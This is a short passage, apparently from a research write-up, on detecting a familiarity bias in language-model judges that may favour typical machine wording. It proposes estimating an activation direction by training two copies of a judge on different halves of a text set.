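Familiarity is a harder case because language models wrote all the original answers. If a judge favours typical machine wording, that preference already affects its scores for the originals, which the probe treats as unbiased. To find a direction for familiarity, an auditor could reuse the exposure experiment, which trains two copies of a judge on different random halves of a set of texts. The difference between the copies' activations on one half, minus the same difference on the other half, would estimate the direction in which exposure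 shifts activations.
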